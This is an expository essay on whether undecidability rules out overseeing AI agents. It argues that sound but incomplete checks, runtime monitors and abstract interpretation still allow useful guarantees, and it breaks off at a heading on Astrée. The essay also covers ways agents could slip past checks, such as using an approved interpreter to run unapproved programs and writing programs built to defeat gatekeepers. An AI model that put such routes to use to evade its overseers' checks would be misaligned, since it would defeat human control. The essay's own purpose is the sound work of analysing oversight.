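# Sound but incomplete checks as an answer to undecidability in the oversight of AI agents

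## The undecidability argument and the check that may say no

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests, such as running code, opening web pages, and sending messages, and returns the results. Overseeing an agent includes deciding which programs and actions to allow. Computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot do, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever do harm. Some authors conclude that nobody can verify or contain a sufficiently capable AI.

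Software engineers have worked under the same limit for decades. A common answer is a check that never approves a harmful program but may refuse a harmless one. Whether this works for AI agents depends on how much useful work the check refuses and whether its assumptions still hold when it is applied to a capable agent.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that takes the text of any program and an input, and always determines correctly whether the program will stop on that input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

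Suppose an algorithm D could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. A program is text, so it can take another program's text, or even its own, as input. This means we could write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If D answers that it would stop, G loops forever; if D answers that it would run forever, G stops. When G is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about G, so no such algorithm can exist.

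If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But waiting can't confirm that a program will never stop, since one that has run for a year may stop in the next second.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of halting to almost all semantic properties, meaning properties of what a program does when it runs rather than how its text looks. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contrasts "does the program always terminate?", which is semantic, with "does the program have a while loop?", which anyone can answer by reading the code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a semantic property for all programs unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does.

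*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Some program q has the property, and we can assume that a program which never produces anything lacks it (if such a program has the property, the same argument works with the roles swapped). For any computation that may or may not halt, we can write a new program that first runs that computation and then behaves exactly like q. If the computation halts, the new program has the property. If it runs forever, the new program never produces anything and so lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide halting, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

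Both theorems rule out a single algorithm that handles every program, always answers, and is always right. We can still know things about particular programs, and it is easy to predict what a program will do if it only prints one line and finishes. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method for every case but leaves open whether someone can settle any given case.

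### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these results to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds. The paper models the machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world through its output. It calls the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, "and allows it otherwise".

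1. Containment needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always returns an answer: true if running R on D harms humans, false if it does not. A procedure Control(R, D) blocks the run when Harm returns true and allows it when Harm returns false.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, so that this part can hurt nobody. If that run finishes, HaltHarm carries out an operation called HarmHumans, which harms people and takes a finite time.
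3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I. Since T and I were arbitrary, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.
5. A superintelligence, the authors assume, must be able to simulate any program at all, and the state of the world can supply any program as data. Deciding harm for this one machine in every situation is then as hard as deciding it for all programs, and containment is incomputable.

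Much of the dispute has been about step 5. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers care about particular programs, never arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

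That last suggestion was probably more persuasive in 2021 than it is now. Agents that write and run their own code can execute arbitrary programs, and removing that ability would remove much of what people use them for. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, rebuild the argument for these agents, which they model as a fixed language model coupled to a computing device. In their simple example, the agent requests a harmless tool, waits for it to return, and then requests a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe exactly when the tool halts. The model's decisions are easy to read here, and the undecidability comes entirely from the tool.

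Fox raises a different objection, that containment depends partly on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer, but an observer with access to the memory could have read the secret before it was erased. Containment defined this way is not a purely semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. This is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for undecidability. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable on the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, and their proof uses HaltHarm directly, without Rice's theorem. The same argument would seem to work on Fox's definition if a leak replaced the harmful act, provided the simulated run leaks nothing by itself. Fox himself suspects that containment is still undecidable on his definition.

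So it seems best to grant the theorem, including for agents that run code. Its result depends on the words "and allows it otherwise", which require a containable machine's controller to allow every harmless run. Step 4 uses that requirement when it treats a block as proof that HaltHarm does harm, and hence that T stops. If the controller may instead refuse whenever it cannot tell, a refusal of HaltHarm does not show whether T stops, and the contradiction does not arise. Approving HaltHarm still amounts to certifying that T never stops on I, so a controller that must never be wrong can approve it only when it has grounds for that conclusion.

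Alfonseca and colleagues come close to making this point themselves. The journal version of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, keeps the same proof but adds that practical methods may use approximate solutions with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But an error rate counts both approvals of harmful programs and refusals of harmless ones, and the proof does not rule out a check whose errors are all refusals.

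Their more serious objection is that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They think the problems people would want a superintelligence for, such as epidemics or climate change, can't be solved under those restrictions. They may well be right, but this is a claim about how much the restrictions reduce usefulness, and no theorem in the paper supports it.

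### A worked example

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, treats it as an open problem and notes that no counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18. He uses it to build a program whose safety is an open problem too. With a file deletion as the forbidden act, the program looks like this:

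```
for n = 4, 6, 8, 10, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete the file and stop
```

The program is short and easy to read, and it deletes the file if and only if the conjecture is false. Testing does not settle whether it will, because a test detects only what happens in the steps it runs. Pérez-Acle ran his version for up to a million steps and saw no violation. A control program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million produced a violation at step 1,001.

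The rule "approve only programs that contain no delete instruction" can be applied by reading a program's text once, which always finishes. It rejects the Goldbach program without anyone having to settle the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, this is a false rejection, the refusal of something safe. Otherwise, it prevents the program from deleting the file. The rule also rejects any program whose delete instruction sits behind a condition that can never hold, such as "if 1 equals 2", and every HaltHarm program whose harmful act is deletion.

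The check still approves many programs, including calculators, sorting routines, and a Goldbach search that prints any counterexample it finds instead of deleting anything. Nobody knows whether the Goldbach search ever stops, but approving it is correct because the rule concerns only deletion.

Pérez-Acle tested the equivalent of this crude rule on small abstract machines, for which an exact answer is computable. The rule admitted 71.9% of all safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. It never admitted an unsafe machine. Since exact classification was possible here, the rejection of safe machines comes from the rule's crudeness rather than from undecidability. The percentages are weak evidence of how the rule would perform on programs that people write.

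The rule is sure to catch every unsafe program only if the delete instruction is the only way to delete a file and the program cannot run text as code. Franco and Gershenson show that if a list of approved tools includes an interpreter (a program that executes other programs given to it as data), an agent can run a dangerous program without requesting an unapproved tool. The rule would therefore have to treat an instruction to run text as code as if it were a delete instruction.

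A related gap separates the rule from the containment argument. The proof needs only one operation known to harm people, while a check on harm in general needs a list of every way of doing harm. It is easy to list the ways of deleting something, but much harder to write a list that covers all harm.

### Sound, complete, and always finished

A check is sound if it never approves anything unsafe, given its stated assumptions, and complete if it approves everything safe. A check that is sound but not complete, such as the no-delete rule, is conservative. Franco and Gershenson define both terms the same way for guardrails placed between a model and its tools, and prove that no algorithmic guardrail is both sound and complete for the programs that behave like a given dangerous one. They conclude that guardrails can offer only "imperfect" safety, a term that covers both guardrails that let danger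 through and those that merely refuse too much.

A rule of thumb has it that a check cannot always stop, always be sound and always be complete, but can have any two of the three. The no-delete rule always stops and is sound. Running each program for a million steps in an isolated copy, and approving it if no deletion occurs, always stops and is complete, but lets through any program that bides its time past the last step. (A limit on how long the program itself may run makes the exact question decidable again, at a cost in computation.)

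Dropping the requirement that a check always stops takes more care. For the property "this program eventually stops", one can run the program and approve it when it stops, which is both sound and complete. But for "this program never deletes the file", Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure eventually approves exactly the programs with that property. The best one can do by waiting is to run the program and refuse it if it deletes the file. This check is never wrong and catches every program that deletes the file, but it never reaches a verdict on a safe program that runs forever. The rule of thumb therefore holds only if "complete" means never refusing a safe program, which is weaker than approving it. The difference matters a good deal when an agent is waiting for approval to start work.

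The no-delete rule is a static check, which means it is applied to a program before the program runs. A runtime monitor intercepts each action while the program runs, before the action takes effect, and can stop it or replace it with another. A monitor would let the Goldbach search start and block the deletion if the program ever attempted it, so it doesn't need to predict whether the search will reach that point.

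This works because "never delete the file" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property is visible in a finite history, so a monitor has a definite moment to intervene. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every customer eventually gets an answer. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come, so there is no definite moment to intervene. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since "no answer within an hour" is visible after an hour. Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule, for example, requires a published report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. A breach of this rule is a difference between two runs, so it cannot be detected from a single run.

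Writers on bug-finding tools sometimes call a tool "sound" when every bug it reports is real, even if it misses many others. This is nearly the reverse of the sense used here. Pérez-Acle's paper uses both senses because he works with two lists. His list of permitted programs is sound in our sense when everything on it is safe. His list of prohibited programs is sound in the other sense when everything on it is a real violation, so an empty list would be sound but protect nobody.

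### The check that refuses everything

A check that refuses every program always stops and never approves anything unsafe, so it is sound in the sense used here, but it is useless. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the physical version, a superintelligence shut inside a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), and observe that a completely isolated machine cannot serve its purpose. Fox, following the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that an AI with no information about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

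Pérez-Acle formalizes usefulness. Within the set P of safe programs, he defines a set O of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. The set A of programs it admits must then satisfy O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning that it admits every program in O and no unsafe ones. A gatekeeper that refuses everything fails if O contains even one program. If O contains every safe program, the gatekeeper must be both sound and complete, which is impossible for "never delete the file". When O contains only some of the safe programs, a gatekeeper that always gives an answer can meet the requirement exactly when some decidable set contains all of O and only safe programs. A set is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a given program belongs to it.

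In his simple example, the gatekeeper admits only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of these programs are safe, and the gatekeeper can recognise them by reading their text. People want a much larger and more varied set of programs from an AI agent, and theorems about sound checks show that any such check will reject some safe programs. Whether anyone wanted to run the rejected programs depends on the work.

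## What theorems say a sound check must reject

A better check can often approve programs that a cruder one rejects. For example, the no-delete rule rejects a program whose delete instruction runs only "if 1 equals 2", but a rule that detected impossible conditions would approve it. Computability theory limits how far such improvements can go, but when we can name the forbidden act, these limits are much less restrictive than they first seem.

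### Exact checks and endless exceptions

A static check that always finishes can be both sound and complete only if the property it checks is decidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) credits this result to a 2006 study by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider of which security policies different mechanisms can enforce. The result holds because a check that always finishes and is right about every program is an algorithm that decides the property, and any algorithm that decides the property can serve as the check. No algorithm decides "this program never deletes the file", so no static check that always finishes can be both sound and complete for that property.

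Amer and colleagues prove a similar theorem about the output of language models. They treat a language model as a generator that turns a prompt and some random choices into a finite string. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is an algorithm that takes the prompt and the output and either blocks or passes the output. They assume that every finite string is a possible output for some prompt. A sound and complete guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

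To see why, suppose a sound guard blocked only forty permitted outputs. We could write those forty into the guard as exceptions. The guard would then pass every permitted output and still block every forbidden one, so it would decide an undecidable policy. The same argument works for any finite number. (A guard may treat the same output differently after different prompts, so the full proof first picks, for each output, one prompt that can lead to it.) However many exceptions developers add, infinitely many false rejections will therefore remain.

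Real language models stop at some maximum length, so the assumption about possible outputs is false of them. With a length limit there are only finitely many possible outputs, so a finite table of the forbidden ones would, in principle, be an exact guard. The difficulty is in finding that guard. The table could be too large to build, since there are more than 10^141 strings of a hundred lower-case letters, and Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit.

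Some policies are decidable without any such limit. For example, a guard can enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases by reading each text once. Policies about what a program will do when run are generally undecidable, and so is a policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic.

The technical report by Amer and colleagues, labelled version 0.1, and Pérez-Acle's paper are both unreviewed preprints. Their main proofs are short and use textbook methods, so the lack of review matters more for Pérez-Acle's simulations than for the theorems.

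### A safe program that its own check must refuse

The argument about exceptions shows that false rejections exist without producing one. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any sound check.

He describes a check as a rulebook with a verifier, V. The verifier takes a program and a certificate, which is proposed evidence that the program is safe, and always finishes with a yes or a no. The rulebook approves a program if V accepts some certificate for it. A certificate might be a mathematical proof, or it might be empty, as with the no-delete rule, where the program's text is enough evidence. Certificates are finite, so we can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on.

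Now consider this program, which we can call q:

```
for c = 0, 1, 2, 3, ...
    if V accepts certificate c for the program q:
        delete the file and stop
```

The program can refer to itself because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that we can write a program that works with a copy of its own text. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, for example.

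Suppose V accepts some certificate for q, say number 5,000. Then q will reach number 5,000, find that V accepts it, and delete the file. The rulebook has then approved a program that deletes the file, so the rulebook isn't sound. If the rulebook is sound, V accepts no certificate for q, so q searches forever and never deletes anything. This means q is safe, but the rulebook does not approve it.

The last paragraph proves that q is safe, but the rulebook can't contain that proof because the proof assumes the rulebook is sound. Someone who trusts the rulebook can reasonably add q to it by hand. The extended rulebook has a new verifier, though, and applying the same recipe to that verifier gives a new program that the extended rulebook omits.

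The program q consists of V's code plus a loop and the machinery for self-reference, and the added part has a roughly fixed length. So for a verifier of n bits, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook omits. Pérez-Acle also built q for four simple sound checks, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters. Each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its check. No check approved its own q, and no q performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

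This result gives one program, of about the verifier's size, that the verifier fails to approve. It does not imply that a check fails on most programs larger than itself. The no-delete rule, for example, fits on one line and correctly approves programs of any length.

Refusing q loses nothing, because q produces nothing. We could attach the same loop to something useful, such as a calculator that looks for its own certificate between sums, and a sound check would have to refuse that calculator too. But the check can approve a calculator that does the same sums without the loop. The theorem therefore forces a sound check to refuse certain programs, which is different from forcing it to refuse every program that does a certain job.

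### What a check can still guarantee

By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always answers can admit every obligatory program and only safe ones exactly when some decidable set contains O, the set of obligatory programs, and lies inside P, the set of safe programs.

The proof is simple in both directions. If we have such a gatekeeper, the programs it admits form a decidable set, because we can test whether a program belongs to the set by running the gatekeeper on it. If we have such a set, the gatekeeper can run the set's membership test and admit the programs that pass. When O is the whole of P, the only set between them is P itself, and the theorem reduces to the one by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider.

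The condition is weaker if the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting forever. The gatekeeper then needs only a procedure that eventually approves every program in the set and never approves one outside it. For example, it can search for a proof that a program is safe, admit the program if it finds one, and otherwise keep searching. Letting the gatekeeper make random choices doesn't help, as long as it must never admit a forbidden program.

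Much therefore depends on which programs go into O, and making many safe programs optional isn't enough. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that receives each request with a tag, mandatory or optional, and must admit every safe program tagged mandatory. Infinitely many safe requests are then optional, but the task is still impossible, because any safe program may arrive with the mandatory tag. It helps if the mandatory programs have a form that an algorithm can recognise, for instance because they all come from a template or all avoid a certain instruction. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a form, or establish whether the programs that people want from an AI agent have one.

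Amer and colleagues urge care in making O small, because blocking a permitted output can cause harm, though designers of conservative checks tend to treat refusals as harmless errors. A guard on a research tool might block the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, and a guard on a security tool might block the unfamiliar idea that reveals a weakness. Suppose a guard must never block a permitted output whose absence would cause harm. If any permitted output might be indispensable, the guard has to pass all of them. O would then equal P, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

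Amer and colleagues concede that several outputs may serve the same need, so a guarantee could require only that one of them gets through. This seems to me to answer most of the worry for programs, because there are usually many ways to write a program for a given job. It is less reassuring for warnings and ideas, where the guard may block the content itself, however the author words it.

### "Infinitely many" is not a rate

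These theorems don't establish how often a sound check refuses something safe. A check can refuse infinitely many safe programs and still refuse them rarely, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a million but only about one in a million numbers in a long range is one.

Amer and colleagues prove that undecidability does not imply a positive minimum rate at which a sound guard must block permitted outputs. For any probability distribution over outputs, such as a deployed model's output distribution, and any small positive number δ, some finite set of outputs has total probability greater than 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this set never passes a forbidden output, and the probability that it blocks a permitted one is less than δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones.

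But someone has to sort the collection into permitted and forbidden outputs, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every finite collection. A low rate of false rejections is therefore always possible in principle, but the rate in practice depends on how much of the sorting people and their tools can do.

Pérez-Acle tested sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions for a simple register machine, a model computer that stores whole numbers and jumps between instructions. These methods permit or prohibit a program only when they have finite evidence and otherwise abstain. For the rule against a forbidden act, they certified 98.2% of the programs and were never wrong. For his confidentiality rule, which requires the same report for either secret memo, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. Because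 the methods prohibit programs as well as permit them, neither figure is exactly the share of compliant programs they approve.

Confidentiality is harder to check than a ban on particular acts, because a single run can reveal a forbidden act, while a leak is a difference between two runs. Suppose a program publishes a zero at once if it receives the first of two memos. If it receives the second, it runs a long computation that may never finish, and publishes a zero if it does. The two reports differ, and the program leaks, only if the computation never finishes. Someone who watches both runs for a year and sees a zero in only one still can't tell whether the program leaks or is merely slow. Pérez-Acle uses this example to prove that no procedure can confirm every leak, and a similar one to prove that no procedure can confirm every compliant program.

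Cruder checks approved a smaller share of acceptable programs as the programs grew. The no-delete rule's approval rate for safe machines fell from 71.9% to 47.3%. The drop was proportionally larger for the confidentiality rule "approve only machines that publish nothing", which admitted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These figures measure the crudeness of the rules, but they suggest that a fixed simple rule may reject a larger share of acceptable programs as programs get more complicated.

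Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden act, and most of those did so within the first few steps. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. This test is unsound because a program can first perform the forbidden act at step 129, though random programs rarely do so that late.

Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them. Each program gets the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite within a time limit. Seven of the gatekeepers were wrong every time. The eighth was always right, but only because it ran each program for the whole time limit, and he proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. On random programs, by contrast, the obstruction was rare in his simulations.

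The second finding is relevant because a capable AI agent could write adversarial programs, but what goes wrong depends on the kind of check. A fast gatekeeper that must always give a verdict can approve a harmful program, while a sound check only refuses a program like q. Amer and colleagues express the danger from an adversary as a minimum expected loss, which is the chance that a user is an adversary, times the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, times the resulting loss. For a sound guard the second factor is zero, so the bound is zero. An agent therefore gains little by writing programs like q, although repeated refusals could tempt people to loosen the check.

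We can learn little about AI agents from these percentages. Pérez-Acle's programs are tiny, and he picks the random ones uniformly from sequences of instructions, which is not how people or language models write code. He says the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

### Why runtime monitors escape

A runtime monitor avoids the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do later. A program's trace is the sequence of actions it has performed so far. A policy forbids some finite traces, and a forbidden trace stays forbidden whatever the program does next. Before each action, the monitor checks the trace with that action added, and either allows the action or stops the program. Amer and colleagues prove that a sound and complete monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace is forbidden, a result that closely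 resembles their theorem about guards.

Checking "never delete the file" at runtime is trivial, because the monitor only has to look for a deletion in a finite list of actions. A monitor a few lines long can therefore enforce this requirement exactly, which no static check can do. A similar monitor can let HaltHarm, the program from the containment argument, run and stop it only if it reaches the harmful act.

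We can also build the monitor into the program by replacing every delete instruction with an instruction to stop. If the original program was safe, it never reached a delete instruction, so the new version behaves the same way. The new version also contains no delete instructions, so it passes the no-delete rule, the crudest of our static checks. Every safe program therefore has an equivalent that passes this rule, provided that deletion happens only through that instruction and the program cannot run text as code. This includes the Goldbach search and q. The theorems about static checks still hold, since they concern programs as written. But when we can name and intercept the forbidden act, undecidability by itself does not rule out any behavior of a safe program.

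A similar trick works for Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule. The program is always given the first memo, whichever memo is the real one. A compliant program publishes the same report either way, so its behavior doesn't change, and a program that would have leaked can no longer reveal which memo is real. In his model, a program only uses a memo to publish a report. But an assistant that reads someone's email needs the secrets for legitimate work, so the trick would often prevent it from doing its job.

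According to Amer and colleagues, a monitor can be exact only if someone lists the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. They also describe how undecidability can return when the violation consists in delivering a string, such as a message to a person or a file that another machine will run. The individual actions, like writing and sending, are ordinary, and the harm is in the content, so the monitor has to decide whether the string is forbidden before it goes out. If the policy on strings is undecidable, no monitor is exact. There is no second monitor when the recipient is a person, but when the string is a program, a second monitor can watch the machine that runs it. The problem is then easy again, because the violation is an action that a monitor can see.

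This boundary, which separates deleting a file from sending a misleading report, seems to me the most important one for AI agents, since much of what they do is write things for people and machines to act on.

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only certain kinds of requirement. Schneider showed in *Enforceable security policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, as Amer and colleagues report. Such a monitor stops a run because of what has happened so far, so it would also stop every other run that begins the same way. It therefore forbids runs only because of a finite beginning, which is what makes a requirement a safety property. Viswanathan, in a dissertation of the same year, required that the monitor's test be computable, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later did the same. Ray has since proved a related result for gates in front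 of an AI agent's tool calls.

Monitors that can do more than stop a program can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, which can also suppress or insert actions. For example, suppose that every payment must come with a receipt. A monitor that can only stop the program must either allow the payment and risk the program halting before it issues the receipt, or block the payment and with it legitimate sales. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the program issues the receipt, and then release both. This works only if the program can continue without seeing the result of the payment, so an agent that waits for confirmation before writing the receipt would be stuck.

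It can be easy to stop a robot from taking a particular forbidden action even when it is impossible to certify in advance that the robot will always follow the rules. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, argue that guarantees about the behaviour of autonomous robots are in general not verifiable at runtime. Their observer can inspect a robot's program and watch its interactions, but they claim that no deterministic procedure will let the observer tell, for all robots, whether the robot will always follow the rules. This does not rule out a monitor that judges one proposed action against a finite record, because their observer has to judge every future situation.

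### Does complexity or generality rule out certification?

Two other papers from 2026 draw stronger conclusions that, if correct, would make sound checks useless for complicated outputs or for systems that improve themselves. Neither paper's proof fully supports its conclusion. One is an unreviewed preprint, and the other shows no sign of peer review.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification fails beyond a threshold of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Hasan proves that any sound proof system has a threshold such that, for every n above it, the system never proves a statement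 of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

Suppose the system proved, for some very large n, that the complexity of some x is greater than n. Then we could write a program that goes through all the proofs until it finds one of this form, and prints the x it mentions. The program needs to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes few digits to write down. So a program much shorter than n bits would print x, even though the system proved that the complexity of x is greater than n.

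Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given level of complexity. But the unprovable claim is about x's complexity, and the system may still be able to prove that x complies. If a policy forbids texts containing some phrase, a guard can read any text, including a record of a million coin tosses, and correctly certify that the phrase isn't there without measuring the text's complexity. For undecidable properties such as "never deletes the file", Hasan's conclusion is true for a different reason. A sound check fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, and only finitely many programs fall below any given level of complexity. His examples also include rules such as a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle, and checking a rule like that for a single recorded situation is probably a matter of arithmetic.

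As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This may be a good idea, but it does not get around the supposed limit. By his definition, a verifier certifies an output when any valid proof of compliance exists in the system, so supplying the proof can save the search for it but can't extend what the system can certify.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that takes the current version of a program and produces the next one. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under this rule".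 He concludes that generality and persistent safety certification cannot both be maximised, because certification can persist only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and such a system is no longer general.

The conclusion about a single system's history doesn't follow from a theorem about all programs, as a small example shows. In this example, a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input. The system modifies itself by running its current version on input 0. If the result is even, the next version returns that number plus two on every input. If the result is odd, the next version runs forever without answering. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns the safe program that always returns 1 into an unsafe one. But if the system starts with the program that always returns 0, its later versions return 2, 4, 6 and so on. The system never stops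 changing what it computes, and every version can be proved safe in one line, because an even number plus two is even.

Adding a gate answers an objection Gumbau Mezquita could raise, that this toy is hardly general. Whenever the system proposes a new version of itself, a sound check examines it, and if the check rejects it, the current version stays in place. If the first version passes the check and nothing gets around the gate, every version that runs is safe. If the check is the no-delete rule, the system can still become any program that has no delete instruction and doesn't run text as code, and a programming language without a delete instruction can express every computation. So under a prohibition of this kind, a system can remain certified through every change and still be able to compute anything computable.

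He discusses checks that refuse some safe systems, but dismisses them in a few lines because he thinks a verifier that rejects a safe system provides no basis for trust. I think this confuses whether a check is useful with whether its approvals can be trusted. A false rejection is a reason to doubt only the check's usefulness, and it is the approvals we rely on when we let a system run.

His other arguments have a similar gap. He proves that any verifier which looks at a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and approves every system that behaves correctly on them, will approve some system that misbehaves on other inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a check that reads code, because a program that contains no delete instruction won't execute one on any input. He also argues that a supervisor of a general AI would have to be a general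 AI too, and so would need its own supervisor, without end. But the no-delete rule is far simpler than most of the programs it approves.

One of his points does apply to the gate. Checking takes time, and a version that acts before its check finishes is running unchecked, so new versions have to wait. A self-improving system behind a gate therefore loses some speed as well as the safe improvements that the check can't recognise.

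## Abstract interpretation: the Astrée analyser on Airbus flight software

The no-delete rule rejects a program even when its delete instruction can never run. To approve such a program, a check has to work out which values the variables can take, and finish even if the program never does. Abstract interpretation is a method for building such checks. Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented it in *Abstract interpretation* as a single framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. A well-known application is Astrée, an analyser that researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed for flight-control software.

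### Running a loop on intervals

An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of values rather than on the values themselves. The simplest description is an interval, so [0, 5] stands for every number from 0 to 5. Take this program:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    if the sensor reads high:
        i = i + 1
    else:
        i = i + 2
if i > 200:
    delete the file
```

The sensor can produce a different sequence of readings on every run, and the analysis has to cover every possible sequence. The analysis starts with i in [0, 0]. Either branch may run, so i is then in [1, 1] or [2, 2]. Where the branches meet, the analyser performs a join, which takes the smallest interval that contains both, in this case [1, 2].

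A join can let in values that no run produces. If the branches added 1 and 5 instead, the join would be [1, 5], which includes 3. The result is an over-approximation, a description that includes everything the program can do and possibly more. The check is sound because the description leaves nothing out, but it is incomplete because the description may include a forbidden act that no run performs.

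When the program returns to the top of the loop, i is either its initial value of 0 or in [1, 2], so the interval there is [0, 2]. The next rounds give [0, 4], [0, 6] and so on. In this program the interval stops growing after about fifty rounds, but in a loop without a limit it could grow forever. Widening prevents that. If a bound is still changing, the simplest form of widening replaces it with infinity, so [0, 2] becomes [0, ∞). Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis always finishes.

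One more pass confirms that the widened interval is correct. The loop body runs only when i is below 100, so i starts each iteration in [0, 99], and the branches lead to [1, 100] and [2, 101]. Combined with the initial value 0, these give [0, 101], which lies inside [0, ∞). The analyser can now keep the narrower interval. After the loop i is at least 100, so it is 100 or 101. The condition i > 200 can therefore never hold, and the check can approve the program.

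This doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because the analyser never has to work out whether a program stops. The cost is that the description is sometimes too loose to be useful. For the Goldbach program, intervals establish only that n is at least 4, so the check has to refuse it. (The eBPF verifier, which vets small programs before they run inside the Linux kernel, is another abstract interpreter.)

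### False alarms and richer domains

Program analysts call a false rejection a false alarm. Many false alarms come from relations between variables that intervals can't express. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10:

```
if x > y:
    z = 100 / (x - y)
```

The division is safe, because x − y is at least 1 whenever it runs. With intervals, the condition narrows x to [1, 10] and y to [0, 9], so x − y lies in [−8, 10]. That interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero.

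The remedy is a richer abstract domain. A domain is the set of descriptions the analyser can use, with rules for calculating with them. The octagon domain adds inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are any two variables and c is a constant. With it, the analyser can record that y − x ≤ −1, which means that x − y is at least 1, so it no longer raises the alarm.

Richer domains take longer to compute. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe Astrée in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007), which they first presented in 2003. They explain that computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables for octagons, and exponentially for polyhedra, which allow linear inequalities over any number of variables. Even octagons required too much computation to cover all the variables at once, so the team used thousands of small octagons with about four variables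 each.

Widening causes false alarms too. Suppose a loop repeats x = 0.5x + 10, starting from x = 0. The value climbs towards 20 and never passes it. The analyser's intervals for x keep growing, from [0, 10] to [0, 15] to [0, 17.5], so simple widening raises the upper bound to infinity. Another pass can't lower the bound, because half of infinity plus ten is still infinity. The analyser then warns of overflow, meaning x may exceed the largest number the machine can store.

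Blanchet and colleagues' widening instead raises the bound through a list of thresholds. With thresholds of 10, 100 and 1,000, the bound rises to 10 and then to 100. It stays there because 0.5 × 100 + 10 is 60, which is below 100. The interval [0, 100] is five times as wide as it needs to be, but it rules out overflow.

### What Astrée proved

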